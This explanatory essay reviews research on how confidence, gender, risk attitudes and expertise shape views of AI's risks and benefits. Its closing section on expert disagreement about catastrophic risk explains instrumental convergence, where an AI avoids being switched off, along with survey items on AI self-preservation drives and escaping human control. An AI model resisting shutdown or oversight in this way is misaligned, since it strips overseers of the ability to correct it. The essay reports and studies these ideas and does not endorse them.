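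The overestimate and the perceived gain are both calculated from people's estimates of their score with ChatGPT, so anyone who inflates that estimate will appear both overconfident and enthusiastic. A link between the two therefore doesn't prove that overconfident people see more benefit in AI. A fair test would measure overconfidence and perceived benefit separately.

*MAILS* (2023) presents an AI literacy questionnaire that includes a measure of self-efficacy, the belief that one can manage problems and learning related to AI. People with higher self-efficacy had more positive attitudes to AI, but their negative attitudes were no weaker. If positive attitudes stand for perceived benefit and negative attitudes for perceived risk, confident people saw more good in AI without seeing less harm. However, the researchers suggest that people may like AI first and then become competent by spending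 time on it.

Experience could also produce both confidence and a high opinion of AI. In *Adopting AI*, experience explained people's support for AI systems much better than knowledge did. In the survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, the chatbot users called "Confident Adopters" were confident in chatbots but may not have been confident in their own judgment.

The effect of confidence depends on what people are confident about. A translator who is sure of her French has less to gain from an AI translation than someone who knows little French. In a study of 249 people that Koch describes, those who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, people who were more confident in their own abilities checked and steered the AI's output more actively, while people who trusted the AI more put less effort into critical thinking.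 Confidence in using AI may therefore raise its perceived benefit, and confidence in working without AI may lower it. A survey that doesn't separate the two kinds of confidence could find either effect, or none.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them for reasons unrelated to confidence in their skills. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks and underestimate how often they use it. When asked for another word for "enjoy", 54% of participants used AI, although almost nobody had said they would. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. In schools, AI may help students only while they are using it. Koch describes a field experiment with 994 students in which one AI tutor raised practice marks by 48%, but the students then did 17% worse than a control group when working without it. Students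 who judged the tutor by their practice marks would overestimate how much it had taught them.

To show that confidence itself changes how much benefit people see in AI, researchers would have to change people's confidence without changing their knowledge. This seems possible, because Xue and colleagues mention earlier research in which telling people how well they had done made them less confident but no more accurate. Researchers could give such feedback to a random half of the AI users in a study and then ask everyone how useful AI is. If that half saw less benefit, lower confidence would probably be part of the cause, although bad news about their performance might also worsen their mood or lower their opinion of the AI.

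### Confident opponents

Research on other technologies gives good reason to doubt that confidence generally makes people favourable towards them. In 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that the strongest opponents of genetically modified food, who saw little benefit in it, rated their understanding of it highest but did worst on a test of science.

*Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) used survey questions about scientific facts that included a "don't know" option. Among people with more knowledge, "don't know" answers fell faster than correct answers rose, so people with some knowledge gave wrong answers where people with less knowledge said they didn't know. For example, out of ten questions, a beginner might get three right and two wrong and answer "don't know" to five. Someone with middling knowledge might get five right and four wrong and answer "don't know"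 to one, while an expert might get nine right and one wrong. Overconfidence is highest among people with middling knowledge. The paper measures it by the wrong answers people chose to give, rather than by subtracting a score from a self-rating.

The paper also found that many negative attitudes to science depended on a combination of knowledge and confidence. They were not concentrated among the people who knew least, contrary to what the knowledge deficit model predicts.

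If AI follows the same pattern, overconfidence would peak at middling levels of knowledge, and a straight line fitted to the two would miss that peak and could even be flat. Confidence might also make people's opinions stronger without making them more favourable, so that confident enthusiasts and confident opponents would cancel out in an average. Researchers could check this by testing whether confident people give more extreme ratings in both directions.

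But AI may be different, because people can try it for themselves. Millions of people have become confident about chatbots by using them, often with good results, while hardly anyone becomes confident about gene editing by doing it. People who feel sure about AI are therefore more likely to be satisfied users than people who feel sure about genetically modified food. Some people confidently oppose AI, but studies that recruit people to use ChatGPT will include few of them.

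### Gender and attitude to risk

Confidence and perceived benefit could also be correlated because both differ between men and women. Das and colleagues found that women rated their own test performance lower than equally skilled men did, with about half the odds of choosing a higher band. In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, women reported knowing less about AI, viewing it less positively and feeling more anxious about it than men did.

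Men and women differ fairly little in their views of AI, however. Sophie Borwein and colleagues asked 3,049 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 to rate from 0 to 10 whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Men averaged 4.38 and women 4.87, NDTV reported. As a rough calculation, if gender correlated at 0.1 with views of AI and at 0.2 with confidence, it would by itself produce a correlation of only 0.02 between confidence and views of AI. So gender could distort a weak link between confidence and perceived benefit but not create a strong one.

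Attitude to risk may matter more. Borwein and colleagues asked participants whether they would prefer a certain $1,000 or a 50% chance of $2,000. The options are worth the same on average, so the choice shows how much people dislike uncertainty. Among people willing to gamble, men and women saw similar risk in AI, according to The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Women saw clearly more risk than men only among people who preferred the certain money.

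The researchers also ran an experiment, described in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), in which participants read about a company adopting generative AI. The researchers varied the probability that this would benefit its workers overall. As the probability fell, support fell more sharply among women than among men. When the gains were certain, men and women supported the adoption about equally, according to Beatrice Magistro, one of the researchers, in *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (Northeastern Global News, 2026). Men and women received the same information about the odds, so differences in knowledge of AI or confidence in it are unlikely to explain the result. Two people can agree about how likely a harm is and still disagree about whether it is worth risking. Someone who is willing to take risks and rates AI favourably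 isn't necessarily overconfident or unaware of the dangers.

Women were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to say they didn't know what the benefits of AI are. Survey researchers might count this as both low confidence and low perceived benefit. In the research on science knowledge, though, "don't know" was often the better answer for people who would otherwise have given a wrong one. Some of the men who named a benefit may have known no more about AI than the women who said they didn't know.

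Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, argue that researchers have relied too much on confidence and skills to explain why women use AI less. In British surveys from 2023 and 2024 with 9,172 respondents, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment. It exceeded 45 percentage points in some groups of younger, digitally fluent people with strong concerns about society. These groups may have had few respondents, and the surveys did not follow the same people over time. But if a lack of skill were the main reason, the gap should be small among digitally fluent people. Some women who use AI less probably feel able to use it but have decided it isn't worth the harm to society.

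## How AI experts and the public weigh the same risks

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) measured how much risk AI experts and the public see in AI, and how much that risk counts in each group's overall opinion of it. They asked academic AI experts and members of the German public to rate 71 scenarios for the next ten years, from AI that "promotes innovation" to AI that "considers humans as a threat". A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026.

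### The German survey

A survey company selected the 1,100 members of the public to match the German population in age, gender, social status and region. (The figure is 1,110 in the 2024 abstract but 1,100 in the paper's tables.) The 119 experts came mostly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each participant used six-point scales to rate how likely each of 15 randomly chosen scenarios was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which one step of the original scale equals 40 points.

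| Average across the scenarios | Experts (119) | Public (1,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and thought most of the scenarios more likely. The gap in perceived risk is only about 0.4 of a step on the original scale, and Brauner and colleagues describe the differences as small. But people's average ratings also varied little within each group. Going by the published test statistics, the average expert's risk rating was about half a standard deviation below the public's average, which would mean that roughly 69% of the public saw more risk than the average expert did.

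Both groups rated the scenarios as somewhat risky and slightly negative overall. These ratings are weak evidence of how either group views AI as a whole, because the researchers chose the scenarios and many were unpleasant.

Only 57 of the 119 people in the expert group called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while 51 said they were well informed and 11 said they had basic knowledge. The researchers found them through their own contacts and email addresses published in journals and at conferences. They approached about 450 people, most of whom did not take part.

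The experts were also younger than the public (median age 36.5 versus 51) and more often men (78% versus 48%). In the North American survey by Borwein and colleagues, women's answers were closer to "risky" than men's by about 5% of the scale. If German men and women differ by as much, the larger share of men among the experts would explain about 3 points of the 15-point gap between the experts' and the public's risk ratings.

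### Two ways to discount a risk

Experts can view a risky technology more favorably than the public does because they rate its risk lower or because they give that risk less weight. Brauner and colleagues estimated the weights with a regression, which finds the combination of risk and benefit ratings that best predicts people's overall ratings. Among the public, each extra point of risk lowered the predicted overall rating by 0.361 points, and each extra point of benefit raised it by 0.703. Among experts, the figures were 0.195 and 0.623. Risk counted about half as much as benefit for the public and about a third as much for experts.

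Suppose Anna, a layperson, rates a system that screens job applications at 30 for benefit and 60 for risk. If she counts risk half as much as benefit, her overall judgment is 30 − 30 = 0, or neutral. Miriam, an AI researcher, gives the same two ratings but counts risk only a third as much as benefit, so her overall judgment is 30 − 20 = 10. Her colleague Jonas also rates the benefit at 30 and gives risk the same weight as Anna does, but he rates the risk at 40, so his overall judgment is also 10. Miriam and Jonas have the same mildly favourable opinion for different reasons, which a survey of overall opinions alone wouldn't reveal.

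The difference matters when we ask whether experts overlook risks. If the system turns out to reject far more good applicants than Jonas thought, he was wrong about the facts. Miriam wouldn't be wrong about them if she had expected that much harm and thought the benefit outweighed it. Anna could still object that Miriam cares too little about the rejected applicants, but they couldn't settle that disagreement by counting how many were rejected.

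On average, perceived risk lowers the public's overall rating of AI by about 12.5 points and the experts' by about 3.8. Experts rate the risks lower and also give them less weight, and these two factors contribute roughly equally to the difference of almost 9 points. Perceived benefit makes a larger difference, about 13 points. The experts' equation also starts from a lower baseline, which offsets part of these differences. Experts therefore rate AI higher mainly because they see more benefit in it, and secondarily because they discount the risks.

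The evidence that experts give risk less weight is also much shakier than the evidence that they rate it lower. The figure of a third comes from comparing experts with each other. Experts who saw a lot of risk in their 15 scenarios had only a slightly lower overall opinion of them than experts who saw little. In an appendix, Brauner and colleagues compared the scenarios instead, using each group's average ratings. For each extra point of risk, the overall rating fell by about as much among experts (0.483 points) as among the public (0.504). The researchers nevertheless write that this analysis confirms that risk influences experts less.

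The affect heuristic, judging something by a general feeling about it, could explain why the two analyses differ. In the public sample, people who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). The link was weaker among experts (−0.30). Someone who dislikes AI may rate every scenario as risky, useless and bad. In a comparison between people, such ratings look like a heavy weight on risk, even if the person never weighed risk against benefit. If more of the public than of the experts judge AI this way, the public will seem to give risk more weight.

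### Where the two groups agree

Experts and the public ranked the scenarios similarly, with a correlation of 0.86 for overall value and 0.73 for likelihood. The table shows some scenarios where they agreed about the risk and some where they didn't. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so their averages have a margin of error of 20 to 25 points.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts / public | Risk: experts / public | Overall value: experts / public |
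|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
| supervises our private life | 61 / 56 | 65 / 67 | −67 / −51 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 55 / 25 | 56 / 58 | −22 / −46 |
| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
| flies and lands airplanes by itself | 45 / 25 | −13 / 37 | 44 / −7 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 39 / −15 |
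| favours certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 | −59 / −33 |
| serves criminals, who misuse it | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −92 / −66 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |

Experts and the public roughly agreed on how likely and how risky job losses were, but the public judged them clearly negative while experts were neutral. Most of this difference comes from perceived benefit, which experts rated at 13 and the public at −14. This may be because experts were thinking about the work machines would do, while the public was thinking about the people who would lose their jobs.

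Two of the largest gaps in perceived risk are for AI that helps people have better relationships (−31 for experts and 33 for the public) and AI that explains its decisions (−51 and 11). The gaps are also large for AI that acts by itself in transport and medicine. Experts considered AI pilots and drivers fairly safe, while the public considered them risky. But experts rated more than a dozen scenarios as riskier than the public did, so a general fondness for AI does not explain their ratings. These scenarios include bias, criminal misuse and AI that writes the news (70, compared with 50).

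Experts rated the end of humanity as a lower risk than AI that makes hiring decisions, presumably because they thought it very unlikely. If "risk" meant only how bad an outcome would be, everyone should have given the end of humanity the maximum rating. Risk ratings therefore mix severity with likelihood, and some of the gap between experts and the public is a disagreement about what will happen. The averages also don't show that experts disagree with each other about catastrophe.

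### American experts and American adults

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) compares an August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults with a survey of experts. Rossi's *When experts and the public see AI differently* (2026) gives the number of experts as 1,013, and *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes them as US residents who have published on AI. Both groups are much larger than the German expert sample. Stanford HAI's yearly review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, also includes some of the results.

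| | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Expect a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Expect a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Feel more excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
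| Feel more concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

These gaps look far larger than those in Germany, partly because Pew reports the share of people on one side of a dividing line, and a modest shift in average opinion can move a large share across it. Pew also asked about AI's effect on broad areas of life, while the German participants rated specific scenarios, many of them unpleasant.

As in Germany, some experts expect job losses and are still positive about AI. At least 12% of the experts must expect both better work and fewer jobs, since 73% expect AI to improve how people do their jobs and 39% expect fewer jobs. For example, a programmer might think AI will make her work more interesting and put some of her colleagues out of work. Questions about positive effects don't measure how much her colleagues' job losses matter to her.

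Experts and the public were both pessimistic about what AI will do to elections and personal relationships. Similarly, both groups in the German results gave high risk ratings to AI that divides society (58 and 47) or reduces our need for relationships with other people (47 and 45).

Experts and the public also both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short (Pew Research Center, 2025). Experts would have little reason to worry about weak rules if they thought AI had no serious risks, so their enthusiasm probably doesn't come from overlooking the dangers. They may think that AI will do a lot of good but could also do serious harm if nobody restrains it.

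But people who agree that regulation doesn't go far enough may want different rules and worry about different harms. One person may want slightly stricter privacy rules, while another wants to ban AI from hospitals.

### Different expectations of progress

Experts and the public may also disagree because they imagine AI with different abilities. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked its own staff and a large sample of US adults what they expect from AI. Among those who responded, 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*).

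A Korean summary of the full report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports sample sizes of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and similar views in the two groups of what AI can do now. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while employed US adults expected 28%. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, which gave a median US growth rate for 2030 of 17.1% based on the staff's answers and 5.4% based on the public's. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that difference.

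Some of those beliefs come from people's own work. Of the staff, 59% said that a task suited to AI takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Both groups could be right, since a programmer at an AI company probably saves more time with AI than a nurse or a shop manager does. But people naturally base their expectations for the whole economy on their own jobs, so the programmer's forecast would be too high and the nurse's could be too low.

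The survey is about progress, and people who expect faster progress don't necessarily see less risk. Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link very similar in the two groups. This suggests that staff expect more unemployment than the public, because they expect AI to take over much more of their work. Pew's experts were less likely than the public to expect job losses, so it matters which experts researchers ask. Anthropic's staff work for one company, and many presumably work in areas like sales or law.

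If a member of the public pictures a better chatbot and an Anthropic engineer pictures a system that can make scientific discoveries, they are rating the risks and benefits of different things. The German survey reduced this problem by describing each scenario, but people could still imagine the same scenario differently. For instance, one person might imagine a driverless car that crashes as often as a human driver, while another might imagine one that almost never crashes.

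### Better information

The simplest explanation for why experts see less risk is that they know more about AI. The strongest version of this explanation is that experts can tell serious dangers from far-fetched ones, so they should see less risk than the public in some scenarios and more in others. The German survey found this pattern. Experts' average ratings also varied more across scenarios, while the public considered most of them fairly risky.

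Bias is a well-documented fault of AI systems. Experts thought it very likely that AI would favour certain groups, but the public rated the likelihood only slightly above the midpoint, so in this case the public, rather than the experts, seemed to overlook a risk.

In some fields where researchers can check the accuracy of risk judgments, experts do better than laypeople. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Thomson and colleagues in which aviation experts judged relative risks better than novices did. But aviation experts can learn from decades of accident records, and no such records exist yet for the next ten years of AI. Brauner and colleagues also cite research by Recchia and colleagues which suggests that experts forecast developments only slightly better than laypeople do.

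Experts also rated some outcomes outside their expertise. Someone who designs neural networks knows why an image classifier fails, but has no special knowledge of whether AI will make people lonely or make many people wealthier. Experts rated both of these outcomes more favourably than the public did too, which looks more like general optimism than expertise.

In Anthropic's survey, experts and the public disagreed mostly about AI's future, which nobody has the facts about yet. This is another reason to doubt that the public misjudges AI because it doesn't know what AI can do. That lack of knowledge should have led the two groups to disagree about AI's present abilities. Experts may still have better grounds for their forecasts, since they have seen how fast AI has improved.

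### Familiarity and self-selection

Brauner and colleagues suggest that risk matters less to experts because they are familiar with AI. An engineer who has seen many models fail, and then fixed them, may come to regard failure as a normal part of the work. Someone who has only read about a failure in the news has seen just the harm. If this explanation is right, people outside the field should also worry less as they use AI more, and frequent chatbot users do tend to expect fewer bad outputs.

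In the latest survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), conducted in June, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. Those figures have barely changed since August 2024, although many people started using chatbots in between. Growing use may have reassured some people while bad news about AI worried others, but familiarity alone hasn't closed the gap between the public and experts.

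Comparing members of the public with one another would better test whether familiarity with AI explains the gap. If it does, those who know AI best should rate and weigh its risks much as the experts do. Even then, they might be familiar with AI because they already liked it. The researchers also measured the German public's familiarity with AI, according to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, and analysed individual differences in a companion paper, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

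Self-selection could explain the gap even if studying AI never changed anyone's mind. Students who expect AI to cure diseases are probably more likely to pursue a doctorate in it than students who find it sinister, so the field would consist mostly of optimists. Some people enter the field because AI worries them, but there would have to be as many of them as enthusiasts to cancel the effect.

Experts may worry less about AI than the public does because familiarity calms them or because optimists choose the field. If familiarity calms people, first-year doctoral students should worry almost as much as the public, and professors should worry much less. If optimists choose the field, the students should already be about as optimistic as the professors. Brauner and colleagues recorded how many years each expert had worked in AI, from 1 to 40, but they treated all the experts as one group in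 their main analysis.

A comparison by years of experience could still mislead, because people who become alarmed may leave the field. Professors would then look calmer than students even if experience had not reassured anyone. It would be better to survey the same students before they start and again several years later, including those who have left the field.

### Professional interest

People whose salaries, research grants or shares depend on AI have a reason to think well of it, which can bias their judgment even when they are honest. This bias would explain why experts are especially positive about AI's benefits, since a researcher who thought AI was useless would have to think the same of her own work.

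Experts' high ratings for some risks count against the idea that they are protecting their field's reputation. People doing that would hardly say that criminals are almost certain to misuse AI, or that regulation may be too weak. However, the engineers who built AI may not feel responsible if criminals misuse it or governments use it to watch citizens. Experts were less worried than the public (44, compared with 57) about AI escaping human control, which would be the fault of the people who built it. This pattern could come from professional interest or from better information. Bias in AI doesn't fit the pattern, because it is often a fault in the system itself and experts rated it much riskier than the public did.

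The academic experts surveyed in Germany generally have less to gain financially from AI than Anthropic's staff, but they still viewed AI more favourably than the public did. This suggests that financial interest doesn't fully explain the difference, although academics also have careers and reputations at stake.

### Who would bear the harm

The public may also see more risk because it has more to lose. The German survey asked how risky each scenario would be "for you personally", so two people could give different ratings and both be right. A translator or call-centre worker might lose their livelihood in a scenario that would create work for an AI researcher. The public rated the risk of AI that "threatens my professional future" at 15, while the experts rated it at −13.

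Job loss is also what Americans fear most from AI. In a late 2025 survey of nearly 52,000 people, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared it, and it ranked first in every state. Economists, including Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), have already found some harm of this kind to young and entry-level workers. If the damage falls mainly on people outside the AI industry, experts could judge their own risk accurately and still misjudge everyone else's.

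But most people don't seem to be thinking mainly of themselves. Communications of the ACM describes an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 US adults, in which 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected one on themselves.

Differences in exposure also can't explain some of the largest gaps. An AI researcher on a plane that flies itself is in as much danger as any other passenger, yet experts rated the risk 50 points lower than the public did. Optimism about technology or better information could explain that gap. The two groups' risk ratings were almost identical for job losses across society, where their exposure differs a lot.

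Brauner and colleagues also asked how harmful each scenario would be for society, but they left these answers out of the analysis because they were very closely related to the ratings of personal risk. This suggests that people didn't distinguish much between danger to themselves and danger to others. The average gap between experts and the public could still differ between the two questions, which researchers could check because the data are public. If the public sees more risk because it is more exposed, the gap should be smaller when both groups rate the risk to society.

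## Why AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk

Experts' average ratings don't show how much they disagree, especially about catastrophic risk. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 99%. Yann LeCun, a leading machine learning researcher, puts it below 1%. Both understand AI far better than most people who answer surveys about it, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

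Many AI researchers think that worried people have misunderstood the technology. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that it may be the other way round, and that some experts dismiss catastrophic risk because they don't know the research on it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

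### Knowing the technology and knowing the arguments

Field asked 111 experts how well they knew eight terms, on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table lists terms from AI safety research in its top half and terms from machine learning in its bottom half.

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
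| Scalable oversight | Ways to check and control AI that is more capable than the people in charge of it | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of AI systems with different final goals to pursue the same subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which computers learn from data | 0% |
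| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how neighbouring things, such as pixels in an image, depend on each other | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is central to many arguments for catastrophic risk. Neither an AI system with the goal of curing a disease nor one with the goal of winning at chess can succeed after someone switches it off, so both have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave them a wish to survive. Scalable oversight deals with a different problem. If an AI writes a program too long and complicated for any person to review, its developers need another way to find out whether the program is safe, such as having a second AI look for faults.

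Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence "well" or "a fair amount". Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the term, so the 21% is not the share who had heard of it, as stated in the paper's abstract.

Many experts were also unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms. For example, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, which Field classed as about as specialised as scalable oversight and instrumental convergence. The gap between machine learning and safety terms was larger among academics, of whom only 26% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization but 70% with instrumental convergence.

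The participants who were most concerned about AI knew more of the safety terms but slightly fewer of the machine-learning terms. So whether experts who know more see less risk depends on what they know more about. A researcher who tested only machine learning might conclude that knowledge reassures people, and miss the opposite pattern for safety concepts.

These are also self-ratings, and some people may have claimed to know a term because it sounded familiar.

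### AI as a tool or an agent

The experts also rated how much they agreed with nine statements, many of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows the share of all participants who agreed with six of the statements, followed by each group's average rating on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

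| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
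| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Although 77% of the experts think technical researchers should be concerned, that statement is too mild to show a consensus about the risks. Since 43% thought the risks overstated, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can believe that a 1% chance of catastrophe deserves serious attention and also that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

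The answers formed two clusters, meaning that people who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others. People in the cluster Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can simply turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People in the other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to believe that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

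The clusters describe beliefs that go together, not two camps of people. Experts rated the statement that AIs will be tools 3.06 on average, almost exactly in the middle of the scale, and many probably hold some beliefs from each cluster. An engineer might expect AI to resist being turned off but still be confident that a well-designed data centre would make resistance useless.

Experts who knew the safety terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field therefore suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

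### A short reading

If experts are sceptical because they haven't encountered the arguments for catastrophic risk, reading those arguments should make them more worried. To test this, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts and asked them to rate the nine statements before and after reading it. One text was from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, summarises the alignment problem. Another was from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mainly about technologies other than AI. A third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which presents a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED news article about blocking the malicious use of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

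After reading the texts, participants were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The texts had similar effects, though participants found Russell's the most convincing. Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts have coherent worldviews that are hard to shift.

A simpler explanation is that the experiment missed a modest effect, which could easily happen when only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. People who have just answered a question may also want to give the same answer a few minutes later. And a page or two of text doesn't make anyone familiar with a field of research, so the experiment is a weak test of whether familiarity would change minds. Larger experiments on telling people about AI risks have mostly involved the public.

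Grace and colleagues got a more informative reaction to the same argument by Russell, which they summarised for some participants as a warning that a very capable AI will follow its instructions to the letter, even when the result is not what people hoped for. Of these participants, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they generally did not think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

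### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

The correlation of −0.23 is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether experts think the risks are overstated. Even that may come mostly from a few safety researchers. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered this part of the survey. They rejected the idea that the risks are overstated much more firmly than anyone else, and they presumably knew the safety terms well. If all seven knew instrumental convergence well, a rough calculation puts the correlation among everyone else close to zero.

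The comparison of 15% with 41% has a similar problem. The 15% is only three or four of the 20 to 26 people who knew scalable oversight. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because their average answer was 1.29 and a single 4 or 5 would have made it higher. If all seven knew scalable oversight, just over a fifth of the others who knew it agreed. This is still lower than 41%, but most of the gap would close if two or three more people had agreed.

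Most of the safety researchers came from one programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. Fellows learn the vocabulary of AI safety, but they usually apply because they are already worried, so their answers can't show that learning the vocabulary made them worried.

Experts who find the basic argument for catastrophic risk convincing will probably read more and eventually come across AI safety concepts such as coherent extrapolated volition, while those who find it far-fetched will stop reading long before that. Skeptics' unfamiliarity with these concepts may therefore be a result of their doubt rather than its cause. Similarly, people who know a lot of theological terms are more likely to believe in God, but few of us would conclude that atheists disbelieve because they don't know the terms.

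Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans gave a median estimate of 9% for the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Those who had thought little about it gave a median of 5%. Grace and colleagues noted that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are concerned.

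Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. Most of those who answered had probably published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Experts interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part, which would make the 77% too high. The low response could also distort the link between familiarity and concern. An expert who knows the safety literature and thinks it worthless has little reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it. If most such experts didn't respond, the sample lacks the people whose answers would count against the idea that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity.

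Survey results also depend on who counts as an expert. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that Grace and colleagues had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers at those conferences know a lot about AI's harms, but many of them study present harms, such as discrimination.

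The survey's results also give reason to doubt that experts are sceptical because they don't know about instrumental convergence, an argument that advanced AI will try to preserve itself. If that were the reason, they should differ most from safety researchers on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. But academics and safety researchers were only 0.36 points apart on that statement, compared with 1.70 on whether the risks are overstated. Overall, 51% of the experts expected such drives and 63% were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", so at least 14% expected the drives without knowing the term. Many experts seem to be in this position, and some of them are still not very worried.

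The best evidence against the explanation comes from sceptics who studied the arguments at length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried participants 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

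The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in an earlier tournament either, although it lasted four months and rewarded people for sharing their best arguments.

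However, nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and only two were experts in a relevant field. The organisers also chose people who already disagreed strongly. A machine-learning researcher who has never thought about the subject might be easier to persuade. The project does show that people can understand the case for catastrophic risk well and still think the risk is very low.

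### What sceptical experts say

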